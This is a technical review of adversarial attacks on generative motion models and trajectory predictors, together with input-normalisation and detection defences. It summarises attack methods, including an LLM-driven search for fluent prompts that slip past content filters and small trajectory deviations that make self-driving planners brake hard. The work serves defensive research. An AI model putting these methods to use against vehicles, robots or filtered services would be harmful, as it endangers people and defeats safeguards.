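# Input preprocessing and off-manifold detection as defences against adversarial inputs for generative motion models

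## Motion models, their inputs and the idea of a motion manifold

A generative motion model is a machine-learning model that takes a condition, such as a sentence, a stretch of past motion or a few key poses, and returns a sequence of poses or positions over time. Animators use these models to animate characters in films and games, and robotics teams use them to generate movements for humanoid robots to imitate. Self-driving systems use a closely related model, the trajectory predictor, to forecast where nearby cars and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds.

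Like other neural networks, motion models can fail badly on an adversarial input, which is an input that somebody has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make the output wrong or to get the output they want. An input that nobody has tampered with is called a clean input. One can defend a model by retraining it, or leave it unchanged and either clean its inputs or check that they look like real movement. Cleaning and checking both depend on a workable idea of what real movement looks like, usually called the motion manifold.

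### What the models take in

Most current systems use one of three designs. An autoencoder compresses a motion into a short list of numbers, a point in its "latent space", and can turn a new point into a new motion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce a motion; flow matching is a variant that learns the direction of travel from noise to data. An autoregressive model builds the motion in order, predicting each piece from the pieces before it. *Motion Generation* (Khani, Rampini and colleagues, 2025) surveys these designs and several more. Blends are common, and *Spatiotemporally Decoupled Autoregressive Diffusion Model for Human Motion Generation* (2026) combines all three. For a sense of scale, the flow-matching model in *HY-Motion 1.0* (Tencent Hunyuan 3D Digital Human Team, 2025) has over a billion parameters and was trained on more than 3,000 hours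 of movement.

An attacker has to work through the inputs a model accepts. Text-to-motion models take a sentence, though not always the one the user typed. In *HY-Motion 1.0*, a separate language model first rewrites the prompt into a structured form and estimates how long the movement should last. Other models take a pose history. The character controller in *Walk Like This* (2026) uses the last 10 frames to generate the next 20, at 30 frames per second, so a third of a second of movement shapes the following two-thirds. Animators may instead supply keyframes, and the model fills the gap between known poses, as *Convolutional Autoencoders for Human Motion Infilling* (Kaufmann, Aksan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated. Or they may draw a target path, like the curve over the terrain that steers the character in a system Holden (2016) described.

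Trajectory predictors take as input the past positions of the road users in a scene, recorded at a fixed time step. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) treats the attacker as another driver, who can change the recorded positions by driving slightly differently, without access to anyone's computer.

A prompt consists of discrete words, which an attacker can swap but cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. Poses, keyframes, paths and trajectories are represented by continuous numbers, and most of the mathematics below assumes inputs of this kind.

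### How a computer stores movement

The simplest format is an array of numbers indexed by frame, joint and coordinate. A skeleton of 22 joints in three dimensions needs 66 numbers per frame. At 30 frames per second, a 12-second clip has 360 frames, or 23,760 numbers. A car's position on a map needs two numbers per time step.

Joint positions are easy to plot and predict, but the format allows bone lengths to change. The alternative is to store joint angles, meaning the rotation of each joint relative to its parent in the skeleton. Software then computes positions by forward kinematics, working outwards from the pelvis one bone at a time, with bone lengths fixed. However, errors add up along the chain. Rotating the shoulder by one degree moves a hand 60 centimetres away by about a centimetre, whereas changing a stored elbow position by one centimetre moves only the elbow and changes the lengths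 of the bones on either side of it. The same numerical limit on an attacker's changes therefore has different effects on the motion in the two formats.

There is no standard format for motion data. In *Back to Basics*, Jin and Haworth (2025) trained a diffusion model on six formats and found that positions gave better fidelity, diversity and training speed, while continuous rotation formats gave better stability. *HY-Motion 1.0* uses both positions and rotations, with 201 numbers per frame: 3 for the body's location, 6 for its orientation, 126 for the rotations of 21 joints and 66 for joint positions. The older format that came with HumanML3D, a widely used dataset of human motion with text descriptions, has 263 numbers per frame and adds velocities and foot contacts.

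Velocities are usually computed from the positions, by subtracting each frame from the next and dividing by the time step. Repeating the operation gives acceleration, and then jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Each differencing magnifies small errors. If one joint is shifted by a centimetre in a single frame at 30 frames per second, the velocities into and out of that frame change by 0.3 m/s in opposite directions, and the acceleration at that frame changes by 18 m/s², nearly twice gravity. By comparison, *Less Noise, More Motion* (Cohan and van de Panne, 2026) reports a joint acceleration of about 2.8 m/s² for real HumanML3D motions. *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect in attacks on classifiers that name an action from a moving skeleton. Small changes of position produced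 severe jitter unless the attack also kept the accelerations close to the originals.

### What makes an input adversarial

The standard definition comes from work on image classifiers, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out as an optimisation problem. Let x be the clean input, f the model, y the correct output and L a measure of error. The attacker looks for a change d that solves

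maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

and x + d is then the adversarial input. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The size ‖d‖ is often the largest change to any single number, so a budget of 5 centimetres lets the attacker move every joint in every frame by up to 5 centimetres along each axis.

A successful attack on a classifier is easy to recognise because the label changes. Motion models return continuous coordinates, which *DTP-Attack* (2026) lists among the reasons attack objectives are harder to define for trajectory predictors. The usual choice for L is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between predicted and true positions over the predicted period. When a model samples several possible futures, Schumann and colleagues also average over those samples. An attacker who wants a particular outcome can instead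 minimise the distance to a chosen false trajectory. In both cases success is a matter of degree, so a report that an attack "worked" should also give the distance in metres.

Two amendments are specific to movement. *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who maximises prediction error minus a penalty for altered bone lengths and speeds, still within a fixed budget. The penalty is needed because a small budget does not guarantee a natural-looking skeleton. Text needs a larger change, since d cannot be added to a sentence. In *Autonomous LLM-Enhanced Adversarial Attack for Text-to-Motion* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the attacker searches for a prompt whose generated motion resembles a chosen target but whose wording differs from an accurate description of that target.

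Because a neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic operations, calculus can give the effect of each input number on the final error. The list of these effects is called the gradient, and it can be used to find d. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) does this in a single step, moving every input number up or down by ε, whichever raises the error. The paper attributes the method's success to the way small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step changes the output by ε × m × n, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each one stays tiny. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its changes mostly cancel out. A network can therefore tolerate ordinary sensor noise and still fail on a deliberate change no larger than that noise.

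Projected gradient descent is the stronger version. The attacker repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed outside. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from many random points on image classifiers and reached very similar error levels each time, so they conjectured that other gradient-based searches would do little better. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, which makes this a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can only query the model and observe its outputs, or attack a substitute model and hope the result carries over.

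Their small input does not give motion models much protection. Ten frames of 66 numbers make 660 inputs, against about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so by the ε × m × n argument motion models should be rather poor targets. Duan and colleagues nevertheless raised the prediction error of all four human motion predictors they attacked.

### The motion manifold

Almost no block of 66 numbers per frame describes a plausible human movement. *Learning Motion Manifolds with Convolutional Autoencoders* (Holden, Saito and colleagues, 2015) defines the motion manifold as the small subspace of possible values that contains valid human motion. According to the paper, a motion can easily leave the manifold if joints bend into positions that no body can reach, or if consecutive frames differ so much that the movement is too fast for a human.

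A skeleton of 22 joints connected as a tree has 66 coordinates and 21 bones. Each fixed bone length removes one degree of freedom, leaving 45. Joint limits restrict the range of what remains, and coordination restricts it further, since arms swing with legs and hips follow shoulders. Cohan and van de Panne compressed each frame from 66 numbers to 16 within their network and lost little quality, provided that the network predicted clean motion. The figure of 16 is specific to one dataset and one architecture, but it gives the order of magnitude. Wang and colleagues put a skeleton at fewer than 100 degrees of freedom and an image at thousands, which is why an attacker can hide a change more easily in an image than in a skeleton.

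For vehicles, much of the constraint on motion comes from physics. Schumann and colleagues describe a car's movement by its acceleration and the curvature of its path, and compute its positions from these. No realistic combination of acceleration and curvature produces a sequence of positions that would require the car to slide sideways or turn on the spot.

The gradient points in the direction that raises the error fastest, and following it need not preserve bone lengths or smooth acceleration. This suggests that a typical adversarial input lies slightly off the manifold, where a defender can detect it or move it back. Some adversarial inputs stay on the manifold and are harder to defend against.

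### Learned manifolds are approximations

Nobody has an equation for the manifold. Researchers estimate it from recordings of clean motion, and the estimate inherits the gaps in the recordings. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Pose Distance Fields for Humanoid Robots*, make this unusually explicit. Their robot has 29 joint angles. They define the distance between two poses as the sum of the absolute differences in angle, and train a small network to estimate the distance from any pose to its nearest neighbour in a large dataset:

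distance(q) ≈ the minimum, over dataset poses q′, of Σ |qᵢ − q′ᵢ|

A distance of zero means that the pose matches one in the dataset. A valid pose missing from the dataset gets a positive distance, so the score can't distinguish it from an invalid one. The score also covers only one pose at a time, so a sequence that flickers between two ordinary poses would pass. *MoManifold* (2024) addresses the flickering problem by learning which joint accelerations are plausible over short segments.

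The recordings are imperfect too. Much of the training data for *HY-Motion 1.0* comes from software that estimates poses from ordinary video, and the paper reports that the model's output after the first training stage was similarly mixed in quality. Its data filters remove abnormal poses and outlying joint velocities, which eliminates tracking errors and presumably some real acrobatics.

Even a well-fitted model may not enforce the rules that define the manifold. Holden and colleagues concede that projecting a motion onto their manifold cannot guarantee joint lengths or ground contact. They trained their autoencoder to restore motions in which a random tenth of the values had been set to zero, and it could then repair motions with half the values missing. But training on clean data, with or without random damage, gives a model no examples of changes an attacker has chosen to defeat it.

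### Prompts have a distribution of their own

This geometry does not apply to text prompts. A prompt can be fluent English and describe an easy movement, yet be unlike any caption in the model's training data. *You Think, You ACT* (2024) gave scene descriptions to existing models trained on HumanML3D, whose captions describe actions, and several quality measures fell. *T2MBench* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,025 prompts chosen to lie outside the usual distribution, and most did poorly on fine-grained accuracy. Neither test involved an attacker. An unfamiliar prompt is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and a defence for a text-to-motion model needs a separate definition of "normal" for text, however it handles motion.

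### Models that drift off the manifold unaided

Generated motion sometimes leaves the manifold even without an adversary. Cohan and van de Panne trained otherwise identical flow-matching models on raw joint positions and varied what the network predicts. When it predicted the velocity from noise to data, a common choice, the generated motions had a jerk of 120 m/s³, compared with 49 for real motion. Predicting the clean motion directly reduced the jerk to 83, and a better choice of training steps reduced it further to 62. Bone lengths also drifted, by 6.8 millimetres per frame in one variant that predicted the noise.

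Their explanation is that clean motion lies on a low-dimensional manifold and noise does not, so a network whose output includes noise must get all 66 dimensions right, and small mistakes push the result off the manifold. A control experiment supports this explanation: when the same models worked on the compressed codes of an autoencoder, the gap in jerk between the two kinds of prediction nearly disappeared.

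The standard quality score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, barely separated the jittery model from the smoother one (0.149 against 0.134, lower being better), because it compares summary features of the motion, which smooth over fast errors. Jerk catches these errors, but *AnimateCanvas* (2026), which computes jitter from third differences of joint positions, cautions that high values can also come from lively action, and that a model can lower its score by moving less. A simple jerk threshold may therefore fail to distinguish an attack from dancing.

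### Cleaning and flagging

Cleaning, or a preprocessing defence, changes every input before the model receives it. *FMP* (2026) demonstrates the principle on a humanoid robot, though with random noise rather than an attack. Its flow-matching model, trained on good motion, pulls jittery movement back towards that data and removes almost all of the added noise. Flagging uses a detector to accept or reject each input without changing it, for instance by rejecting any pose too far from its nearest neighbour in a dataset. Cleaning risks damaging legitimate inputs and gives no warning of an attack, which a detector does, though with some false alarms. Somebody still has to decide what the robot or car does after an input is flagged.

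## Setting the threat model from known attacks on motion models

Whether to clean inputs, flag them or do both depends on who might tamper with them and how. A threat model states which inputs the attacker controls, how much they can change them, what they know about the system and what they want to happen. For a self-driving car, it could be as short as "another driver, with no access to our software, can shift their own car by up to 20 centimetres and wants us to brake hard".

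Each part of the threat model narrows the choice of defence. For example, keeping the model's parameters secret is only useful if attackers need them. Someone who can already edit numbers inside a robot's computer probably has simpler ways to cause harm than changing a pose by three millimetres, so a defender should be cautious about assuming that much access. Published attacks give some indication of what is feasible, although most target models closely related to motion generators rather than the generators themselves.

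### Measuring success without a class label

A defender has to choose how to measure success, and two measures can give opposite impressions of the same attack.

An attack's damage is usually measured by the growth in displacement error, often as a percentage. Percentages can mislead because they depend on how accurate the clean prediction was. When Duan and colleagues attacked a human motion predictor called LTD, its error 80 milliseconds ahead rose by 191%, from 12.2 to 35.5 millimetres. Its error one second ahead rose by only 84%, from 114.3 to 210.5 millimetres, but that increase is about four times as large in millimetres. Anyone setting a robot's clearance from a worker's arm needs the error in millimetres.

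Displacement error also ignores direction, which matters on a road. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore added four measures of average deviation, one each for left, right, forwards and backwards:

deviation = (1/T) Σ (pₜ − sₜ) · uₜ

Here pₜ and sₜ are the predicted and true positions at step t, T is the number of predicted steps, and uₜ is a unit vector in the chosen direction. They assumed that an error would probably change the car's decisions once it reached 1.85 metres, half the width of a lane.

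An attack's success rate depends on the threshold for success, which is sometimes very low. *CtrlAttack* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) targets models that turn a still image into a video in which an object follows a given path. Its black-box attack succeeded on 81–89% of videos, but any increase in path error counted as a success, and the average error rose by only 9–13%.

If the attacker wants a specific motion, the natural measure of success is similarity to that motion. Distances between corresponding joints work poorly because two good kicks can differ in timing and direction. Miao and colleagues instead compare features from a network trained to match motions with descriptions.

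The measure closest to real harm is an attack's effect on the actions of the robot or vehicle. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) counted how often a robot still completed its task. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacks the component that scores candidate trajectories in generative driving planners, to cause safety violations. Measuring actions takes more work because it requires running a simulator or a planner as well as the model.

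Generators that sample their outputs can give different results on the same clean input, so a fair test compares several attacked samples with several clean ones. Duan and colleagues did not attack any generative predictors, but they guessed that their attack would do less damage there because some of the sampled futures might still be right. That would be little help to a system that acts on a single sample.

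### Text prompts

ALERT-Motion, by Miao and colleagues, is the main published attack on text-to-motion generators. It is a black-box attack that targeted MDM and MLD, two diffusion models trained on HumanML3D. MDM generates poses directly, while MLD works in the latent space of an autoencoder.

The attack uses GPT-3.5 to search for prompts. Starting from a randomly chosen description of a movement, GPT-3.5 writes variations and polishes them into fluent sentences. The attack feeds these prompts to the generator, scores how closely each resulting motion resembles the target, and returns the scores to GPT-3.5 as text to improve the next batch. With 20 prompts per batch and 50 alternating steps of refining and updating, this comes to at least several hundred queries per target. Instead of a perturbation budget, the attack requires the prompt's similarity to an accurate description of the target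 to stay below 0.4, where 1 means identical.

The paper assesses the attacks with a separate evaluation model and gives no single success rate. The evaluation model ranked 20 descriptions, including the target's true description, by how well they fitted each generated motion. Random guessing would rank the true description first for one motion in 20. Against MLD, the true description came first for 6 of 20 attacks, compared with 8 of 20 target motions. Against MDM, the counts were 7 for both attacks and targets with 100 denoising steps, and 9 for attacks and 8 for targets with 1,000.

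ALERT-Motion looks almost as good as an honest prompt on these 20 targets, but the sample is small. In a test on 100 targets, the true description ranked first for 27 of the attack's motions, compared with 54 of the target motions themselves. For two older attacks adapted from image generation, it ranked first for 20 and 22, so ALERT-Motion was only modestly better at reaching the target.

ALERT-Motion's main advantage was the fluency of its prompts. Miao and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. ALERT-Motion's prompts scored between 113 and 179, while those from older attacks, which tend to insert odd names or mix languages, scored between about 1,100 and 3,100. The original HumanML3D captions scored 391, so a perplexity filter strict enough to catch this attack would also reject ordinary captions. The average similarity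 to the honest description was about 0.07, far below the limit.

The attack is useful only when something blocks the plain description of a motion, such as a content filter on a public service or a list of forbidden commands on a robot. Otherwise, someone who wants a generator to produce a kick can usually just type "kick". A defender who blocks descriptions can also check the generated motion, which will still be a kick however the prompt was worded. Miao and colleagues conclude that existing content filters would miss their prompts, but they base this on the similarity and fluency scores and did not run the attack against a working filter. They suggest larger training sets and adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) as defences, but tested neither.

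When Miao and colleagues published ALERT-Motion at the AAAI conference in April 2025, they wrote that there had been no research on attacks or defences for text-to-motion models. The closest later work, *T2VAttack* (2025), describes black-box prompt attacks on text-to-video models, with separate objectives for the video's meaning and its movement over time. Defenders of motion generators still have to rely largely on ALERT-Motion's small experiments.

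### Pose histories

Duan and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who can alter joint positions after a motion-capture system has recorded them. They attacked four deterministic predictors based on convolutional networks, using three datasets.

Their budget scales with the body. The attack finds the smallest box that fits the poses, takes its shortest side and allows each coordinate to move by 1% to 5% of that length. On Human3.6M, a standard motion-capture dataset, 1% is about 3 millimetres. (The paper gives the unit as metres, but its numbers only make sense in millimetres.)

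At this smallest budget, prediction errors rose by 22% to 295%, depending on the model, the dataset and how far ahead the model was predicting. For LTD on Human3.6M, a change of 3 millimetres per coordinate raised the average joint error 400 milliseconds ahead from 61 to 155 millimetres. Random sensor noise of 3 millimetres would be unremarkable, so a defender can't simply reject inputs that are off by a few millimetres.

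Penalising unnatural motion weakens the attack but does not make it harmless. In a separate comparison with a longer-range version of LTD, the unconstrained attack raised the 400-millisecond error from 62 to 213 millimetres, while the attack with penalties on speed, acceleration and bone length raised it to 157 millimetres. The penalties also reduced the attack's effect on acceleration by almost 90% and its effect on bone lengths by more than 60%, so a detector based on either quantity would have a much weaker signal. Even so, the altered motion appeared to shake when Duan and colleagues animated it, although individual frames looked normal. *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2026) also aims to make changes less noticeable, in attacks on action classifiers.

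Attacks on the most recent frames do the most damage. When Duan and colleagues restricted the attack to the last of LTD's ten input frames, the 400-millisecond error still rose from 62 to 104 millimetres. Attacking the first three frames raised it only to 65. This makes defence harder, because the latest frame has no later frames to compare it with. A system can wait for one more frame before acting, but this delays its response.

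Choosing the most accurate predictor and checking whether an action classifier still recognises the movement both look unpromising as shortcuts. Accuracy on clean inputs did not track robustness. A version of TrajectoryCNN with a 50-frame history had the lowest clean error on Human3.6M at 80 milliseconds, but it was the most vulnerable model on that dataset. One of the four predictors had a built-in classifier, and at the smallest budget the attack changed fewer than 4% of its correct labels, even though the predicted positions were badly wrong. A correct label is therefore weak evidence of a clean input. The low figure is also weak evidence of the classifier's robustness, because the attack wasn't aimed at the classifier.

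### Vehicle trajectories

The attacker here is again another driver. Zhang and colleagues assume that this driver computes a slightly altered path and follows it, perhaps under software control, so the victim's sensors record the attacker's true positions.

Zhang and colleagues tested three predictors on three datasets, plus a version of one predictor that also uses a map, for a total of ten combinations. One of the three, Trajectron++, is probabilistic and returns several possible futures, but they scored only the most likely one. By default the attacker could move each recorded position by up to 1 metre, which keeps a car of average width inside its lane. Speed, acceleration and jerk also had to stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average.

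With white-box access, the attack raised average displacement error (ADE) by 167% on average across the ten combinations. About 62% of attacks produced an average deviation of more than half a lane's width. The models were state of the art at the time, and newer ones may be more or less vulnerable.

A one-metre limit is generous, since a car that wanders that far within its lane is noticeable. On the Apolloscape dataset of urban driving, the full attack raised ADE by 239%. With a limit of 0.2 metres, ADE still rose by 86%, and 27% of attacks caused prediction errors of more than half a lane. A limit of 0.2 metres therefore seems a sensible starting point for a threat model. Attacks are also harder to sustain over time. When a single path had to mislead every prediction over three seconds, ADE rose by 142% on average, and 22% of attacks caused errors of more than half a lane.

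Keeping the model secret gave little protection. Zhang and colleagues also ran a black-box attack using particle swarm optimisation, which moves ten candidate changes towards whichever has worked best so far, for up to 100 rounds. It did about as well as the white-box attack, though it changed the path more. They attribute its success to the small search space, since an Apolloscape history has only six positions, or 12 numbers, and the physical limits restrict the search further. An attacker needs far less guidance to search 12 numbers than to search the pixels of an image.

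An attacker may not need to query the victim's model. Zhang and colleagues computed altered trajectories for one model and tried them on another, and 90.25% raised the error above its clean level. However, this is another low threshold. On average, transferred attacks caused only about 16% as much error in Trajectron++ as in the model they were built for. The figure was above 60% for FQA, a simpler predictor that relies mainly on the last two positions. Using an unusual model may weaken a transferred attack, but it does not stop someone who can query that model.

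An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why a defender should measure the victim's actions as well as prediction error. A car drove alongside the victim and deviated by no more than half a metre over three seconds. The predictor's average error to the left grew from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, so the car appeared to be changing lanes, and the victim's planner braked at 12 m/s². That exceeds the software's limit for normal driving and risks a collision from behind, but the attack counts as a failure under the half-lane threshold because the error was too small. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the attack in a simulator on Baidu Apollo 6.0, a real self-driving system.

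*DTP-Attack* requires the attacker to know only whether the prediction went wrong by more than a chosen amount. The method starts from an altered trajectory that already fools the model. It then makes the alteration much smaller by repeatedly taking a small sideways step and a small step back towards the original path, keeping each step only if the model is still fooled. With changes below 0.45 metres, it made a car appear to be starting a false manoeuvre, such as a turn, in 41–81% of cases. When the goal was only to increase the error, errors grew by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2.

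In the experiments, the yes-or-no answer depends on the model's predicted positions, which another driver can't see. A real attacker would need a copy of the predictor to practise on, or would have to infer the answer from something visible, such as the victim's brake lights. Limiting queries is therefore more useful for a cloud service than for software that ships inside thousands of cars.

### Target paths

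*CtrlAttack* is a recent attack on the path inputs that some models use to guide motion. It targets video generators, but a character-animation model that follows a drawn curve takes a similar input and could have a similar weakness.

Xu and colleagues give the path a small extra velocity in each frame, so that the displacement builds up gradually:

new position at frame t = old position + (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₜ)

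The smooth black-box attack builds its velocities from a few slow cosine waves, which rules out sudden jumps. In tests on one generator, it succeeded on 85% of videos, compared with 22% when each frame's change was independent of the others. The attacker therefore had a reason to make smooth changes besides avoiding notice, which is a problem for any defence that looks for jitter.

Xu and colleagues' measure compares the object's movement with the original path rather than the altered one, so a generator that followed the altered path perfectly would also count as a victim. A better test for this kind of input would check whether the output moved by much more than the input did, as it clearly did in the pose attack by Duan and colleagues.

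The white-box version has higher success rates (90–94%), but it alters how the model samples its internal features. No defence that works on inputs can stop an attacker with that kind of access.

### Camera images

Some robots and pose estimators take camera images as input, which gives an attacker many more numbers to change. Chen and colleagues attacked diffusion policies, which generate a robot's actions from images, in simulation and with white-box access. On a task that involved moving a can, changing each pixel by at most 3% of its range cut one policy's success rate from 92% to 2% or less, while random noise of the same size left it at 88%. A visible patch covering about 5% of the image was less reliable. It cut another policy's success rate with the can from 98% to 16% but had no effect on a simpler lifting task. In *LatentStealth*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) attacked models that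 estimate body pose and shape from images, and raised their average errors by 17% to 58% with changes that are hard to see. Their method uses the model's gradients, so a defender should treat it as a white-box attack, although they describe an attacker who sees only a few of the model's outputs. Neither paper tested a defence.

### Matching defences to inputs

A defence only helps if it acts on the input that the attack changes. Cleaning a pose history does not protect a robot policy that works directly from images, but a system that estimates poses from video and then predicts movement can check both the video and the poses. Trajectory predictors that use a map also need to protect the map, and the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) includes attacks that corrupt it. The survey also lists attacks that use diffusion models to create realistic trajectories, which are harder to flag as unusual.

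The table below lists defences for each input format. Direct tests on motion models come mainly from work on vehicle trajectories. Zhang and colleagues tried smoothing and an acceleration rule, and *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) examines averaging over noisy copies of the input. Most of the other entries are candidates that a defender would have to test.

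| Input | Attack to plan for | Ways to clean it | Ways to flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | Fluent prompts that avoid describing the target (Miao and colleagues) | Rewrite prompts into a standard form | Compare prompts with training captions; check the generated motion |
| Pose history | Changes of a few millimetres, strongest in the last frame (Duan and colleagues) | Normalise, filter, average over noisy copies, or reconstruct with a motion model | Check bone lengths and accelerations; measure distance from the motion manifold |
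| Vehicle trajectory | Small deviations that a real car can drive (Zhang and colleagues; *DTP-Attack*) | Filter, average over noisy copies, or reconstruct | Check how much acceleration varies; compare with normal driving |
| Target path or keyframes | Slow drift away from the intended path (Xu and colleagues) | Reconstruct from plausible paths; filtering should do little against slow drift | Compare with the path the user originally supplied |
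| Camera image | Faint pixel changes or a visible patch (Chen and colleagues; Li and colleagues) | Denoise or reconstruct the image before the model encodes it | Test the image for tampering; check the estimated poses or planned actions |

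## Normalising poses, trajectories and prompts

Normalising an input means converting it to a standard form, so that every clip starts in the same place, faces the same way and uses the same body and units. Most motion models do some of this already because it makes training easier. Normalisation defends a model by discarding information, so it blocks only changes to the discarded part of the input.

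### Six steps for a pose history

The procedure starts by moving the root joint, usually the centre of the hips, to the origin. *One for All* (2026), which combines skeletons from many kinds of sensor, subtracts the hip position in the first frame from the whole sequence. *Dyadic Human Motion Prediction* (2021) subtracts the hip position separately in every frame. Either way, an attacker gains nothing by shifting the whole recording. Subtracting it in every frame also removes any false drift across the room, but it removes the path of real walking too. A model that needs the path must receive it separately, for example as the root's velocity, which the HumanML3D format includes according to *MotionDuet* (2025).

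The next step rotates the body to a standard heading. *Dyadic Human Motion Prediction* rotates the first pose until the shoulders line up with one axis and the spine with another, then applies the same rotation to every later pose. This would turn a person who is lying down upright. *Analysis of Motor Signatures of Social Adaptation in Autism* (2026) uses the line of the pelvis and rotates the body only about the vertical axis, which seems safer for general use. This step removes one angle that an attacker could otherwise vary, but the attacker can still twist one part of the body against another or tamper with the joints that define the heading.

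*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves that no continuous rule can pick a standard orientation for every set of points when there are more points than dimensions. Any rule will therefore have some inputs for which a tiny change makes the chosen orientation jump. For example, Agrawal, Borer and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Generative Motion Editing via Scheduled Inpainting*, define the heading as the direction from the first position to the last. If somebody walks in a circle and stops 2 millimetres in front of where they started, moving the last position back by 4 millimetres rotates the whole clip by 180 degrees. A parked car has the same problem, so the orientation of a car's body is a better source for its heading.

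The third step restores fixed bone lengths by forward kinematics. Working outwards from the root, software keeps each bone's direction and resets its length:

new joint = new parent + standard length × (old joint − old parent) / ‖old joint − old parent‖

*Learning Reactive Human Motion Generation from Paired Interaction Data Using Transformer-Based Models* (2026) prepares its training data this way. *NECromancer* (2026) keeps bone lengths constant by removing the translation of every joint except the root, so the other joints have only rotations.

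Restoring bone lengths should completely defeat one published attack. In *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition*, Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto (2021) fooled action classifiers by changing only bone lengths, which they suggest a person could do with clothing or a fake arm extension. When each length could change by up to 10%, the attack succeeded on over 70% of clips for one classifier trained on a small dataset, HDM05, and on just over 10% for the same design trained on the larger NTU RGB+D. The attack preserves the direction of every bone, so resetting the lengths gives exactly the same skeleton with or without the attack. Tanaka and colleagues did not test this defence, but it follows from the geometry. It does not stop an attacker from changing the bones' directions.

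Clipping then moves any joint angle outside its anatomical range back to the nearest limit, so an elbow that bends backwards becomes straight. Clipping does very little against small changes. Moving a wrist by 3 millimetres at the end of a 25-centimetre forearm turns the forearm by about 0.7 degrees, a small fraction of the elbow's range of roughly 140 degrees. An attacker who wants to avoid notice also has reason to stay within the limits. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) argues that a change will go unnoticed only if bone lengths, joint angles and speeds all stay close to normal.

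Resampling to a fixed frame rate removes uneven timing. *Analysis of Motor Signatures of Social Adaptation in Autism* interpolates between recorded frames to get 490 evenly spaced frames from each seven-second trial. Resampling prevents an attacker from gaining by dropping or repeating frames, unless the time stamps are false, in which case it produces false speeds. Stretching every clip to the same number of frames, by contrast, is a bad idea for motion generators because it erases the difference between walking and running pace.

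Finally, software scales each feature by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. This does not restrict the attacker, since anyone can reverse the scaling.

By a rough count, normalisation reduces the numbers an attacker can change in ten frames of a 22-joint skeleton from 660 to 419. Fixing bone lengths removes 21 of the 66 numbers in each frame, fixing the root removes another 3, and fixing the heading removes one angle from the whole sequence. A car's history of six positions goes from 12 numbers to 9. If an attack's strength grows in proportion to the number of inputs, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued for linear models, normalisation weakens it by about 37% for the skeleton and 25% for the car.

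### Attacks on six motion forecasters

The most useful evidence on what normalisation can fix comes from Medina and Loh (2024), *Fooling Neural Networks for Motion Forecasting via Adversarial Attacks*. They tested six models that predict human poses up to a second ahead, using the Human3.6M dataset at 25 frames per second. They ran white-box gradient attacks and, in separate tests, rotated, moved or stretched the input.

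Two of the gradient attacks were iterative versions of Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step method, one with momentum and one without. Each ran for ten steps within a budget of 0.1% or 1% of the body's vertical extent, which is about 1.7 or 17 millimetres per coordinate for someone 1.7 metres tall. Medina and Loh also adapted DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers that looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. Their version has no fixed budget. The table gives the average joint error in millimetres. For the two budgets, it shows only the iterative attack without momentum, as both gave similar results.

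| Forecaster | Clean input | 0.1% budget | 1% budget | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-GCN | 74.7 | 86.1 | 239.5 | 89.5 |
| PGBIG | 75.2 | 96.9 | 173.7 | 86.7 |
| MotionMixer | 71.2 | 72.3 | 84.1 | 101.9 |
| siMLPe | 67.5 | 131.3 | 281.1 | 86.9 |
| HRI | 66.4 | 115.2 | 264.1 | 82.1 |
| MMA | 65.3 | 107.1 | 250.8 | 79.7 |

With the larger budget, errors more than doubled for every model except MotionMixer. Medina and Loh attribute its robustness to its input, which is displacements between frames rather than positions. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because they scaled the budget to the range of each model's input, and displacements are small numbers. At the 1% budget, the measured change to MotionMixer's input was 0.2, against 11.5 for HRI. DeepFool changed MotionMixer's input by 2.6 and raised its error by 43%, a larger increase than for any other model. On two other datasets,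 though, DeepFool changes of about the same size raised MotionMixer's error by 1% or less, so displacements may still help.

For the other tests, Medina and Loh rotated the input about the vertical axis by up to a full turn, moved it sideways, and stretched or shrank it by up to 30% along one axis. Most of the models made much worse predictions after rotations and translations, even though these don't change the distances between joints. STS-GCN was particularly sensitive. MotionMixer's error stayed nearly flat when the body moved sideways, as expected, because adding a constant to every position does not change the displacements.

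The failures probably come from how the models were trained. *History Repeats Itself* (Mao, Liu and Salzmann, 2020), which introduced HRI, describes a common way to prepare Human3.6M, in which every pose is put on one subject's skeleton and global rotation and translation are removed. A model trained on such data gets no examples of bodies that face another way. Normalising in training but not in use therefore creates a weakness that an attacker can exploit without computing gradients.

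### Why normalisation stops rotations but not gradient attacks

Let N be the combination of moving the root to the origin and turning the body to a standard heading. If somebody rotates the whole input by R about the vertical axis and shifts it by t, then

N(Rx + t) = N(x)

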